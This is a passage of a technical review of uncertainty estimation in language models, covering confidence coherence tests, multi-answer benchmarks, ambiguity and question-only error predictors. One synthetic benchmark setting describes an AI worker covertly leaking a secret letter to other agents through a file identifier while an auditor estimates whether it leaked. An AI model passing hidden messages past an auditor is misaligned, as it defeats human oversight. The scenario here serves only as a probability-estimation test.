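All these tests compare confidence with correctness. Matta and colleagues also ask whether a model's confidences are consistent with one another, which they can check without knowing how uncertain the model really is. They hold their 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, a reasoning model, to four requirements:

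- Confidences in rival answers to a question should add up to one. The questions come from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with unambiguous answers.
- Confidence in a two-step question should equal confidence in the first step times confidence in the second step given the first. The questions come from MuSiQue, which chains facts together.
- A two-step question should not get more confidence than its second step alone.
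- Rewording a question should leave the confidence unchanged. ParaRel supplies the same facts in different wordings.

These are the results, along with the usual measures on SimpleQA:

| Measure | Stated confidence | Agreement among samples |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.559 | 0.825 |
| Calibration error (root mean square) | 0.778 | 0.251 |
| Average distance of the total from 1 | 5.055 | 0, by construction |
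| Average departure from the product rule | 0.060 | 0.257 |
| Two-step question given more confidence | 4.9% | 31.0% |
| Average change under rewording | 0.025 | 0.163 |

Stated confidence was far worse at predicting errors, yet it did better on the last three tests. Matta and colleagues explain that nearly all the stated confidences were close to 1. A model could pass all three tests by always stating a confidence of 1. If a model gives every question the same confidence $c$, rewording a question does not change its confidence, and no question gets more confidence than its second step. The departure from the product rule is $c - c^2$, which is under 0.05 when $c$ is 0.95 and zero when $c$ is 1.

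Adding up the confidence a model states in rival answers exposes this behaviour. If a model gives six different answers and states near-certainty for each, the total is close to six, when it should be at most one. Matta and colleagues found totals of about that size. But they asked for each confidence separately, straight after the answer it concerned, so the model had no list of rivals to compare that answer with. Tian and colleagues' prompt for several guesses does provide such a list, and it produced better calibration. This suggests that some of the incoherence comes from how the question is put.

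The calibration results reverse those of Tian and colleagues, who found stated confidence better calibrated than agreement. The models, prompts and questions differ. Near-certainty produces little calibration error on TriviaQA, where GPT-4 is usually right, but a large error on SimpleQA. If every stated confidence were close to 1, a calibration error of 0.778 would mean an accuracy of about 22%.

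### What incoherence does and does not rule out

Matta and colleagues argue formally that a violation means either the model's beliefs are incoherent or the measurement fails to reflect them. Because a violation does not show which, the 31% is not enough to conclude that agreement among samples does not measure belief.

The paper suggests using the rewording test to decide whether the fault lies with the model's beliefs or with the measurement. If a score is stable under rewording and still breaks the rules of probability, the beliefs are at fault. But agreement among samples was not stable, as rewording changed it by 0.163 on average. By this test, the measurement may still be at fault, although the paper elsewhere describes the violations as failures of the model itself.

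Chance is another possible explanation for the violations. Suppose a model gives its leading answer 60% of the time, both to a two-step question and to the second step alone. With 16 samples of each, the two-step question will appear to get more confidence about 43% of the time. This will still happen nearly a quarter of the time if the true rates are 50% for the two-step question and 60% for the second step, which coherence allows. Matta and colleagues reply that taking more samples made violations larger, but in that test they measured changes under rewording. In five other models, the violation rate for two-step questions ranged from 14% to 40%, and the standard errors imply that each rate was calculated from roughly 14 to 40 questions.

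A perfectly coherent model could also fail the test because it is wrong about a fact. Suppose the question is where a film's director was born. The model is wrongly confident that Ann directed the film and rightly confident that she was born in Lyon, so it gives "Lyon" 90% confidence. The second-step question names the true director, Ben, and the model gives its best answer for his birthplace only 40%. These confidences are consistent because they concern different people. The test still counts them as a violation, because Matta and colleagues always supply the correct answer to the first step. The product rule test has the same flaw. Supplying the model's own answer to the first step would remove it.

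These points show that the 31% figure does not measure how often the model's beliefs are incoherent, but they do not show that the beliefs are coherent. Even real incoherence would not show that the model has no beliefs to measure. People often judge a combination of events more likely than one of its parts, and few would conclude from this that people have no beliefs.

In Matta and colleagues' results, agreement among samples broke the two-step rules far more often than stated confidence did, yet it was much better at separating right answers from wrong ones. This counts against their argument that a score must be coherent to be useful for decisions such as when to withhold an answer, because withholding the least certain answers requires only a good ranking. Coherence matters once someone uses the scores as probabilities, for instance to weigh the harm of a mistake or to combine confidence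 in several steps.

The requirement that confidences add up to one applies only when a question has a single right answer. A model asked for a medication for type 2 diabetes could state 90% confidence that metformin is a valid answer and 80% confidence that a sulfonylurea is, without inconsistency.

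## Questions with more than one right answer

Most of the tests described so far assume that each question has one right answer, so a model that gives different answers to the same question must be wrong some of the time. But a question such as which medication to take for type 2 diabetes can have several right answers, so a model's answers can vary without any of them being wrong. Tomov and colleagues worked out how uncertainty scores should behave on both kinds of question, then tested the theory on questions with several right answers.

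### Splitting total uncertainty in two

Let $p^*$ be the true distribution over answers to a question and $p$ the model's distribution, both after grouping answers by meaning. Tomov and colleagues define total uncertainty as the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p(y)$ when the answers $y$ come from the true distribution. It splits exactly into two parts:

$$-\sum_y p^*(y)\log p(y) \;=\; \underbrace{H(p^*)}_{\text{aleatoric}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_y p^*(y)\log\frac{p^*(y)}{p(y)}}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

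The first part is the entropy of the true distribution, which depends only on the question. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the model's distribution from the true one, which is zero when the two match and grows as they move apart. Counting all of this divergence as epistemic assumes that a good enough model could match the true distribution.

If a question has a single right answer $y^*$, the entropy of the truth is zero and the divergence reduces to $-\log p(y^*)$. On the type 1 diabetes question, a model that outputs "insulin" 60% of the time has an epistemic uncertainty of 0.51 nats, and one that outputs it 1% of the time has 4.6 nats.

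Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time. If both answers are valid and equally likely, the model's distribution is the true one and the divergence is 0. If only one is right, the divergence is $-\log 0.5$, or 0.69 nats. Semantic entropy is 0.69 nats in both cases because the samples look the same.

### Why entropy works when one answer is right

Two theorems connect the entropy of a model's answers to its epistemic uncertainty on single-answer questions. The first gives a lower bound on epistemic uncertainty when entropy is high. A model that spreads its answers widely can't give any answer, including the right one, a very high probability. If $\alpha_\delta$ is the highest probability any answer can have when the entropy is at least $\delta$, then epistemic uncertainty is at least $-\log \alpha_\delta$.

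In the sotorasib example, the three answers have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.90 nats. With three possible answers at that entropy, no answer can have a probability above about 0.64, so epistemic uncertainty is at least 0.44 nats. The actual value is 0.51, since the right answer has a share of 0.6. This lower bound weakens as the number of possible answers grows. With ten, a single answer could have a probability of 0.81 at the same entropy, and the bound would fall to 0.21.

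Low entropy offers no such guarantee, because the model may have settled on a wrong answer. The second theorem therefore gives only a probability. Let $\gamma_\delta$ be the lowest probability that the model's top answer can have when entropy is at most $\delta$. If the top answer is right, epistemic uncertainty is at most $-\log\gamma_\delta$, which is small. If it is wrong, the right answer has at most $1-\gamma_\delta$, so epistemic uncertainty is at least $-\log(1-\gamma_\delta)$, which is large. A model whose average loss $\bar L$ (the average of $-\log p(y^*)$ over questions) is low can't make many mistakes of this size:

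$$\Pr\bigl(\text{EU} \le -\log\gamma_\delta \mid H(p)\le\delta\bigr) \;\ge\; 1-\frac{\bar L}{-\log(1-\gamma_\delta)\,\Pr(H(p)\le\delta)},$$

where EU is epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose 70% of questions have an entropy below 0.098, so their top answers each have a probability of at least 0.98. The top answer is then right on at least 82% of those questions if the average loss is 0.5 nats, and on at least 27% if it is 2 nats.

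The second theorem assumes much of what a user wants to establish. On single-answer questions, the average loss is the average epistemic uncertainty, so the theorem assumes the model is rarely badly wrong and shows that its confident answers are mostly right. It gives no way to tell which confident answers are wrong.

Together, the theorems explain why semantic entropy does well on benchmarks such as TriviaQA. Tomov and colleagues say this success follows necessarily from testing on questions with zero aleatoric uncertainty. If so, a good result on these benchmarks is little evidence that entropy measures missing knowledge in general.

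### Why it fails when several are

Tomov and colleagues prove that when questions can have more than one right answer, no function of the model's answer distribution can identify epistemic uncertainty. Take any distribution $p$ over $K$ answers. If the true distribution equals $p$, the divergence is zero. If the only right answer is instead the one the model considers least likely, $p$ gives it a probability of at most $1/K$, so the divergence is at least $\log K$. Any score computed from $p$ alone has the same value in both cases.

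Even when a question has only one right answer, the spread of a model's answers doesn't determine its epistemic uncertainty. If three answers have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the epistemic uncertainty is 0.51, 1.20 or 2.30 nats, depending on which one is right. A wide spread does always imply some epistemic uncertainty in this case, but when several answers are right, a model can have a wide spread and no epistemic uncertainty. Assuming that the model's average divergence from the true distribution is low doesn't solve this, because a model that matches that distribution has to vary its answers on questions with many valid ones.

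The proposition covers only scores computed from the answer distribution. A method that also reads the question might do better, since the wording of "Name one European country" shows that many answers are valid. Tomov and colleagues note that entropy would be informative again if every question were known to have many equally likely answers, but low entropy would then be a bad sign, because it would show that the model was giving too little probability to some valid answers. Entropy is hard to interpret when we don't know how much variation a question calls for.

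They make a similar argument about ensembles, which estimate epistemic uncertainty from disagreement among models. Suppose three models each always name a different diabetes drug, so they disagree as much as possible. If the three drugs are equally common in the true distribution, the average of the three models still matches it exactly, and the divergence is zero.

A Bayesian could reply that disagreement among the three models is the right measure here, because each model is wrong about the distribution and someone who had to choose among them would have a lot to learn. The example therefore shows a conflict between two definitions of epistemic uncertainty more than a failure of ensembles to measure what they are meant to measure.

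### A test using Wikipedia counts

Testing the theory requires questions with a known distribution over several right answers. Tomov and colleagues built two such sets, MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*, from existing collections of questions with several answers. A model first rewrote each question to ask for one answer, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" The researchers then searched English Wikipedia for passages containing both a keyword from the question and a valid answer. Another model checked whether each passage stated the fact.

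Each answer's share of the confirmed passages served as its true probability. For the fire triangle, the search found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. Removing questions where at least one valid answer had no passages left 468 questions in MAQA\* and 2,553 in AmbigQA\*.

The researchers drew 30 answers per question from six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, three of them base models and three tuned to follow instructions. They measured how often, of two questions, the one with the higher uncertainty score also had the higher divergence. As with AUROC, 0.5 is chance. TriviaQA served as the comparison with one right answer. These are the ranges across the six models:

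| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.69–0.79 | 0.49–0.56 | 0.56–0.64 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Linear probe | 0.65–0.75 | 0.57–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Probe with two hidden layers | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

Disagreement among models was the most consistent score on TriviaQA but was no better than chance on MAQA\*. Another method, designed for questions with several answers, checks whether a model changes its answer after seeing a wrong one in the prompt. It reached only 0.53 to 0.60 on MAQA\*.

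The linear probe had the best result on MAQA\* for all six models, though never above 0.65. The researchers trained the probes to predict the divergence from the model's internal state at the end of the question. Probes trained only to separate low from high divergence had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.71 on the two new sets, so the researchers' conclusion that the internal state contains no more information than the answer distribution does is too strong. The probes may also have done poorly for lack of data, since each MAQA\* probe had only about 312 training questions.

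The paper describes the results as "near-random", which fits MAQA\* better than AmbigQA\*. When the researchers used semantic entropy only to separate low from high divergence, its AUROC for a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model was between 0.73 and 0.78 on AmbigQA\*, depending on the cut-off. They attribute this to the many AmbigQA\* questions where one answer dominates the counts, which makes them nearly single-answer questions.

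Results for Gemma models of different sizes fit the theory well. The figures are for semantic entropy:

| Parameters | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| 4 billion | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 12 billion | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| 27 billion | 0.93 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

Semantic entropy was more reliable for larger models on TriviaQA but less reliable for them on MAQA\*. Tomov and colleagues suggest that a small model often knows none of the valid answers and produces arbitrary ones, so variation in its answers still indicates ignorance. As models learn more of the valid answers, this variation has less to do with ignorance. An evaluator who tested only on TriviaQA would conclude that semantic entropy becomes more trustworthy as models grow.

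### What the counts can stand for

These results depend on whether Wikipedia counts give a true distribution. The 29% probability for oxygen, for example, comes from those counts and not from any fact about fire. Tomov and colleagues argue that a model with unlimited training data would reproduce the distribution in that data, so the counts should come from text of the kind that models train on. They acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models approach such a distribution.

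They repeated the counts on two other large collections of text and got similar distributions. Semantic entropy did no better with either, scoring between 0.53 and 0.55 on MAQA\* for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The agreement shows that the counts are stable, but they may still measure the wrong thing, because how often texts mention a fact may differ from how often people would give it as an answer. For example, a passage on the fire triangle is likely to mention all three components, but people asked to name one might nearly always say oxygen.

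More seriously, the measure penalises a model for consistently giving the same valid answer. Tomov and colleagues assign a probability of 0.01 to valid answers that never appear among the samples, since the divergence would otherwise be infinite. A model that always answers "heat" then has a divergence of about 1.9 nats. A model that answers a single-answer question correctly half the time has only 0.69, so the model that is always right is rated as more ignorant. The penalty also depends on the arbitrary choice of 0.01, and assigning 0.001 would raise it to about 3.4.

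In the test, the tuned models gave a single answer to most questions, even those with several valid answers. Tomov and colleagues regard this as a defect because the models fail to represent the range of valid answers. This is a problem if someone wants a model's samples to reflect a population, such as the range of treatments that doctors prescribe. It isn't a problem if they want one valid medication and the model always answers "metformin".

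A model's answers can also diverge from the truth without the model being uncertain, as the confident "cortisol" answers show. The MAQA\* results therefore leave open whether semantic entropy tracks a model's belief. They do show that it is a poor indicator of how far the model's answers are from the counts, which single-answer benchmarks could not have revealed.

### Varying the source of uncertainty

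If a user would accept any valid answer, the test should check that the uncertainty score is low whenever the answer is valid. Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, built such a test from the original MAQA questions. GPT-5 wrote three versions of each question, and people checked and edited them. The first version has a single right answer. The second accepts any of several, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out essential information, as in "When was that building constructed?"

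This produced 539 sets of three questions, each set on one subject. The researchers ran 16 uncertainty methods on five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4.1. On the underspecified questions, they counted a response as right only if the model asked for clarification, pointed out the ambiguity or declined to answer. They mixed these questions with the single-answer ones, because the models got nearly all of them wrong. These are some of the prediction-rejection ratios:

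| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, plus underspecified questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Sequence likelihood | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Degree score | 0.555 | 0.394 | 0.372 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.448 | 0.302 | 0.336 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Every method did worse when several answers were right, but most stayed well above chance. This failure is milder than the one on MAQA\*, probably largely because the two tests use different targets. A model that always names the same valid faction is confident and right in this test, but it would count as far from the truth on MAQA\*.

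With sequence likelihood, the loss arises because a model that divides its probability equally among $N$ valid answers gives each a probability of $1/N$ and an uncertainty score of $\log N$, even though every answer is right. This does not explain why stated confidence had the largest loss, since a model could state 95% confidence in each of ten valid answers.

The comparison is not fully controlled, because the two kinds of question differ in more than the number of right answers. Single-answer versions include extra details that pick out one answer, and questions that accept several answers are easier. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 69% of the single-answer questions right and 76% of the questions with several answers. The prediction-rejection ratio adjusts for overall accuracy, but not for differences in the kinds of mistake the model makes on each.

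The size of the drop may also depend heavily on the model. Goloburda and colleagues report separate results for the three smallest models, where semantic entropy averages 0.58 on questions with one right answer and 0.55 on questions with several. Either the two larger models account for most of the overall drop, or the separate results come from a different calculation.

Underspecified questions often make uncertainty scores too low, because models settle on one interpretation and answer it consistently. None of the three smallest models asked for clarification on more than 3.5% of these questions. Questions with several valid answers make scores too high, so raising or lowering the threshold for flagging an answer would reduce one kind of failure but increase the other.

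Missing context also fits poorly into the division between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. No amount of training would teach a model which building the user means, but the model could find out by asking. Goloburda and colleagues therefore distinguish sources of uncertainty by whether the system should look something up, give any valid answer, or ask the user.

### Taking ambiguity into account

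If scores fail because they don't account for how many answers a question has, supplying that information should help. Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tested this with questions such as "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" The answer could be 256, the total, or 21, the number before the game stops getting harder. They found that a model's error rate rose steeply with semantic entropy on unambiguous questions but varied much less on ambiguous ones.

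The researchers trained a small network to predict errors from an uncertainty score. They then trained a version with two parts, one for ambiguous questions and one for unambiguous ones, and weighted the parts by how ambiguous each question was. In some runs they used the dataset's ambiguity labels, and in others the output of a classifier trained to predict those labels. These are prediction-rejection ratios for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model:

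| Score and dataset | Score alone | With ambiguity labels | With predicted ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| Semantic entropy, TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| Effect of a wrong answer in the prompt, TriviaQA | 0.204 | 0.196 | 0.568 |
| All six scores, AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| All six scores, TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

Predicted ambiguity often helped more than the labels it was meant to predict. This is more likely because the classifier passes on information about errors than because, as Staliūnaitė and colleagues suggest, a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label. The classifier's inputs are uncertainty scores, and its AUROC for ambiguity on TriviaQA was only about 0.62. In the third row, the labels did not help, but using the classifier's output nearly tripled the result.

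The labels therefore give the fairer estimate, an improvement of 0.03 to 0.05 for semantic entropy. When the network already had all six scores, the labels added at most 0.02. Knowing that a question is ambiguous seems to help a little, but far less than the theory might suggest. One reason may be that a yes-or-no label doesn't show how many answers are valid or how likely each one is.

The TriviaQA labels also cast doubt on its use as a benchmark with one right answer per question. Staliūnaitė and colleagues say about 16% of the questions are ambiguous, but their own results imply a much higher share. The Qwen model was right on 75.9% of unambiguous questions, 67.5% of ambiguous ones and 71.9% overall, which is possible only if nearly half the questions were labelled ambiguous. A language model assigned these labels, and it may have labelled too many questions as underspecified. Even if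 only 16% are ambiguous, some of the errors and variation on TriviaQA could come from the questions.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues also cite the 2025 paper that introduced MAQA, which found that entropy and agreement among samples still predicted errors well when questions had several valid answers. Tomov and colleagues point out that the models in that study had to list all the valid answers at once. A model that knows the fire triangle can give the same three components every time, so variation in its lists again suggests missing knowledge. Asking for the full list may therefore be a simple way to make these scores usable, at least when the list is short.

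#### Estimating ambiguity from the question

Another approach is to estimate aleatoric uncertainty separately. The usual method has a model write several clarified versions of a question and answer each one. If the answers differ between versions, the method attributes the difference to ambiguity in the question. Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026), in *From Answers to Interpretations*, argue that gaps in the model's knowledge can still distort this estimate. A model that lacks information about the alternatives may give the same answer for all of them, hiding the ambiguity. It may also answer two equivalent versions differently, creating apparent ambiguity where there is none.

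One test kept the clarified versions of each question fixed and changed only the model that answered them. On AmbigQA, the AUROC for detecting ambiguous questions differed by up to 4.2 points between a larger and a smaller model of the same family. The estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty were also correlated, at up to about 0.5.

Their alternative groups the clarified versions by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups, much as semantic entropy does with answers, but without using answers. Averaged over three datasets, the best variant reached an AUROC of 0.633, against 0.609 for the best method that used answers. It also needed far fewer model calls. *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026) objects that methods requiring repeated passes through a model are too slow for answering medical questions in real time.

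An AUROC of 0.63 leaves most of the problem unsolved. The method also does not cover fully specified questions with several valid answers, such as the one about type 2 diabetes medication. Every clarified version of that question would have the same meaning, so the estimate would be zero no matter how many drugs were valid.

### Invented settings with exact probabilities

Dai and colleagues avoid the problem with Wikipedia counts by writing the process that produces the outcomes. In one setting, an AI worker half the time leaks a secret letter to other agents by placing it at a fixed position in a file's 16-letter identifier. Otherwise, the letter at that position is random. An auditor sees the identifier and a memo that narrows the secret letter to a range of $m$ letters.

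Suppose the letter at the fixed position falls in that range. If the worker leaked, any particular letter in the range had a probability of $1/m$, and if not, $1/26$. The two cases were equally likely at the start, so

$$P(\text{leak}) = \frac{1/m}{1/m + 1/26} = \frac{26}{26+m}.$$

If the memo gives a range of eight letters, the probability that the worker leaked is 76%. Even if it gives the exact letter, the probability is only 96%, because a random letter sometimes matches by chance. A model that reports 76% in the first case has zero divergence from the correct probability, although 76% leaves considerable doubt about whether the worker leaked. In any single case, a benchmark that recorded only the outcome could not distinguish this justified uncertainty from a lack of knowledge.

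The researchers can also control how much uncertainty there is and where it comes from. In the credit setting, a predictor that knew the rules and saw all eight factors that affect default would still be wrong 2.6% of the time, because of a random factor that no memo reveals. Hiding the company's cash buffer raises the error rate to 10.8%. Doubling the frequency of the random factor instead, with all eight factors visible, raises it to 5.2%. Someone could remove the uncertainty about the cash buffer by looking it up, so whether that uncertainty counts as aleatoric depends on what information the model is supposed to have.

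With 25 worked examples in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 5.5 came closest to the true probabilities in the leak and credit settings. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest in a third setting, where the question is whether a journal or conference will accept a paper. More examples did not always help. In the third setting, GPT-5.6 Luna's average divergence rose from 0.199 nats with no examples to 0.411 with 50, while the average divergence of Jev, a model built to output probabilities, fell from 0.248 to 0.203.

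A forecaster who gave the overall acceptance rate of 24.1% for every paper would be perfectly calibrated and would have a divergence of about 0.36, based on the entropies that Dai and colleagues publish. With 50 examples, Luna had a higher divergence than this forecaster.

Researchers can also use exact probabilities to check the tests themselves. Dai and colleagues used samples of ordinary outcomes to estimate a strict form of calibration error, which measures gaps within subgroups of cases. Even the true probabilities had an estimated error above zero. A small calibration error on a real dataset may therefore come from the limited number of cases.

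Dai and colleagues do not use ProbabilityBench to test whether any uncertainty score predicts the divergence. A researcher could ask a model for its probability several times per memo and check whether its answers vary most on the cases with the largest divergence. Unlike MAQA\*, this test would have an exact target, but a score that worked on invented rules might not work for facts learned in training.

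## How much can be predicted from the question alone

Suppose a model answers 90 of a benchmark's 100 easy questions correctly and 30 of its 100 hard ones. An uncertainty score that depends only on the type of question, say 0.1 for easy and 0.7 for hard, cannot separate right answers from wrong ones of the same type, so its AUROC within each type is 0.5. Its AUROC over the whole benchmark, which is the standard test, is still 0.81. Of the 9,600 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the score orders 6,300 correctly, reverses 300 and ties 3,000. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (6,300 + 1,500) / 9,600.

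In general, AUROC is a weighted average of two parts,

$$A = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{between}},$$

where $w$ is the share of pairs in which both answers come from the same type of question. In the example, $w$ is 0.31, the AUROC within types is 0.5, and the AUROC between types is 0.95. The more types a benchmark has, the smaller $w$ becomes. With 14 subjects of equal size and similar difficulty, only about 7% of pairs come from the same subject, so the overall AUROC contains very little information about how well a score ranks answers within a subject.

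A score that reflects the model's knowledge can have a lower AUROC than one based only on question type. If a score ranked the wrong answer above the right one in 75% of pairs, both within and between types, its AUROC would be 0.75. This is lower than the type-only score's AUROC, even though only the 0.75 score could help a user find the ten easy questions that the model gets wrong.

### Predicting a model's errors with a small encoder

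To find out how closely real benchmarks resemble this example, Seo and colleagues built a question-only predictor, which takes the question as input but nothing from the model that answers it. They asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model a set of questions and marked its answers. They then used sBERT, a network with 22.7 million parameters, to turn each question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and trained a small classifier to predict the marks from these numbers.

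The classifier predicted Llama's errors with an AUROC of 0.83 on ParaRel, a set of facts such as which field a person worked in, and 0.67 to 0.70 on five other datasets. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it reached 0.86 on ParaRel. However, on Explain, which asks for a description of a named person, place or work, the classifier's accuracy was 65.7%, lower than the 68.4% it would have achieved by always predicting an error.

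A question-only predictor still learns something about Llama, because its training labels record which questions Llama got wrong. But it cannot detect whether Llama has learned a particular fact, except where the question's wording gives a clue.

A question's wording often helps predict whether a model will answer it correctly. For example, a question about an obscure composer is hard because few texts mention the composer, so a model is unlikely to have learned the answer. The benchmark isn't necessarily flawed if the name alone predicts the error, but a probe would need to predict errors better than the name does before its AUROC counted as evidence of anything more specific.

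### Three shortcuts

Seo and colleagues describe three main ways in which a question can give away the mark without any information about what the model knows.

Incomplete answer keys can make errors predictable from the question alone. ParaRel includes a question about which field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and accepts only "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine, so "mathematics" is marked wrong. If this happens often, a classifier can learn to predict an error whenever a question is about someone's field of work. Similarly, SimpleQuestions includes a request for "a TV action show" and accepts only one Japanese series. Incomplete keys can also inflate the measured performance of uncertainty scores that involve no training, such as semantic entropy. A model's sampled answers to the Bernoulli question will vary because several answers are valid, and the key will reject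 most of them, so semantic entropy gets credit for predicting mistakes in the key.

A question's subject area can also help predict whether the model will answer correctly. ParaRel covers 31 subject areas, and in most of them Llama was either nearly always right or nearly always wrong. Recognising the area is therefore almost enough to predict whether Llama's answer is right, which explains why the encoder did so much better on ParaRel than elsewhere.

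Question format matters because some formats are easier to guess. On Mintaka, a set of factual questions written by crowd workers, Llama got 73% of the yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of those asking for a number.

### Taking the shortcuts away

To control for format, Seo and colleagues removed yes-or-no and numerical questions from Mintaka, and removed questions that compare two given options from HotpotQA, whose questions usually require linking two facts. To control for subject area, they trained the classifiers on some subjects and tested them on others. They compared the encoder with a probe that reads Llama's hidden state just before it answers. They also tested a confidence score, the average probability of the likeliest first tokens after an instruction to answer in one word. The training data set only how many tokens to average, so this score is almost unfitted. These are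 the AUROCs:

| Dataset | Encoder | Probe | One-word confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| ParaRel, separate subjects | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Mintaka | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Mintaka, both controls | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| HotpotQA | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| HotpotQA, no comparisons | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| Explain | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Explain, separate subjects | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.62 |

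The probe beat the confidence score on all four datasets without controls, by as much as 0.22, but the confidence score was ahead on three of them once controls were added. Much of the probe's initial advantage apparently came from information about which kinds of question Llama fails.

The confidence score's performance held up, but this does not show that the score reflects knowledge, because the two controls do different things. Removing comparison questions changes the test for every method, and it lowered performance by 0.04 for the confidence score, 0.07 for the probe and 0.15 for the encoder. Training on separate subjects only handicaps methods that learn from subjects. The confidence score does not learn from them, so this control only gives it a different set of test questions. The new ParaRel questions still come from 16 areas, and the score could still be benefiting from differences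 in difficulty between those areas.

Without the instruction to answer in one word, the confidence score fell from 0.71 to 0.60 on ParaRel. Seo and colleagues suggest that models without this instruction tend to begin by repeating words from the question, to which they can assign high probability whether or not they can answer correctly.

### Subtracting one AUROC from another

Seo and colleagues estimate how much of a probe's performance comes from the model side by subtracting the encoder's AUROC from the probe's. On ParaRel, the difference is 0.06 in the original version and 0.13 in the version with separate subjects. They conclude that probes use more model-side information once the shortcuts are gone.

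AUROCs do not add up in this way. Because an AUROC cannot exceed 1, a second source of information has less room to help when the first is already good. A standard statistical model gives an idea of how much this matters. Assume that each source produces a score with a bell-shaped distribution, equally wide for right and wrong answers, and that the two sources are independent among right answers and among wrong ones. Convert each AUROC $A$ to $z = \Phi^{-1}(A)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The best combination of the two sources then satisfies

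$$z_{\text{both}}^2 = z_{\text{question}}^2 + z_{\text{model}}^2.$$

Suppose the model-side information alone has an AUROC of 0.70. Adding it to question-side information with an AUROC of 0.58 raises the AUROC to 0.71, a gain of 0.13. If the question-side information already has an AUROC of 0.83, adding the same model-side information raises it to 0.86, a gain of only 0.03, so the model-side information appears about four times as valuable in the first case.

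Applying the formula in reverse to the ParaRel results gives an AUROC of about 0.78 for the model-side information in the original version and 0.69 with separate subjects. So the probe may have used less model-side information after the control, although subtraction suggests that it used twice as much. The formula's assumptions are crude, but any reasonable alternative would also have a ceiling, and differences between AUROCs are not comparable across datasets with different starting points.

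The published difference for HotpotQA also contains an error, because it was calculated with 0.684, the encoder's result on another dataset, HaluEval. Using the 0.701 reported for HotpotQA reduces the difference from 0.12 to 0.10.

sBERT also represents questions crudely, and Llama's hidden state may capture a composer's fame or a question's structure much better. Subtraction attributes everything in the question that sBERT missed to the model side. This may inflate the estimate of the model side, while the ceiling may lower it.

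Seo and colleagues do not apply the method to single-number scores such as semantic entropy. They argue that a single number is too compressed to carry high-level information about the question. That seems wrong, since the score in the opening example is a single number and carries only information about the question. The practical obstacle is that nobody can split one number into a question part and a model part. An evaluator could get around this by training a question-only predictor, adding the score as an input, and checking whether the predictions improve. That comparison would work for any score, although the ceiling would still affect the size of the improvement.

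### Predicting another model's errors

A second language model can extract much more information from a question than sBERT can. If its activations predict the first model's errors as well as the first model's own activations do, the prediction probably relies on information that both models get from the question.

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, trained 7- and 13-billion-parameter models on about 20,000 graded answers to predict whether an answer was right, and tested the predictions on MMLU. Mistral 7B predicted Llama 2 7B's errors with a higher AUROC than Llama 2 7B predicted its own. On a version of MMLU without answer options, classifiers using general-purpose sentence encoders did about as well as probes on the models' own activations. Kapoor and colleagues conclude that learned uncertainty estimates are probably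 not specific to a model.

However, their predictors saw the answer as well as the question. Mistral might have done better simply because it knew more of the right answers and could check Llama's. Xiao and colleagues tested their 70-billion-parameter Llama and 72-billion-parameter Qwen predictors on MMLU both with and without the answers. When the predictors saw only the questions, they were no more accurate than a rule that always predicts success, so AUROC is the more informative measure:

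| Predictor | Model whose errors it predicts | Question only | Question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |

Qwen was much better than Llama at predicting Llama's errors when the answers were visible, but only slightly better when they were hidden. Most of its advantage therefore came from its ability to check answers, which has nothing to do with whether Llama knew them.

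The question-only column suggests that models may be very slightly better at predicting their own errors than each other's. The two models had an average AUROC of 0.755 on their own errors and 0.743 on each other's. In two pairs of smaller models, the average advantage was 0.009 and 0.005. These differences all favor self-prediction, but they are no larger than the variation between runs. The same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model predicted its own errors with an AUROC of 0.719 in one run and 0.730 in another.

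Xiao and colleagues also trained a single predictor on the records of eight models. Given only the questions, it was about 2 percentage points more accurate than predictors trained on one model's record. Data about other models would not help if each model failed different questions, so this is further evidence that models tend to fail the same MMLU questions.

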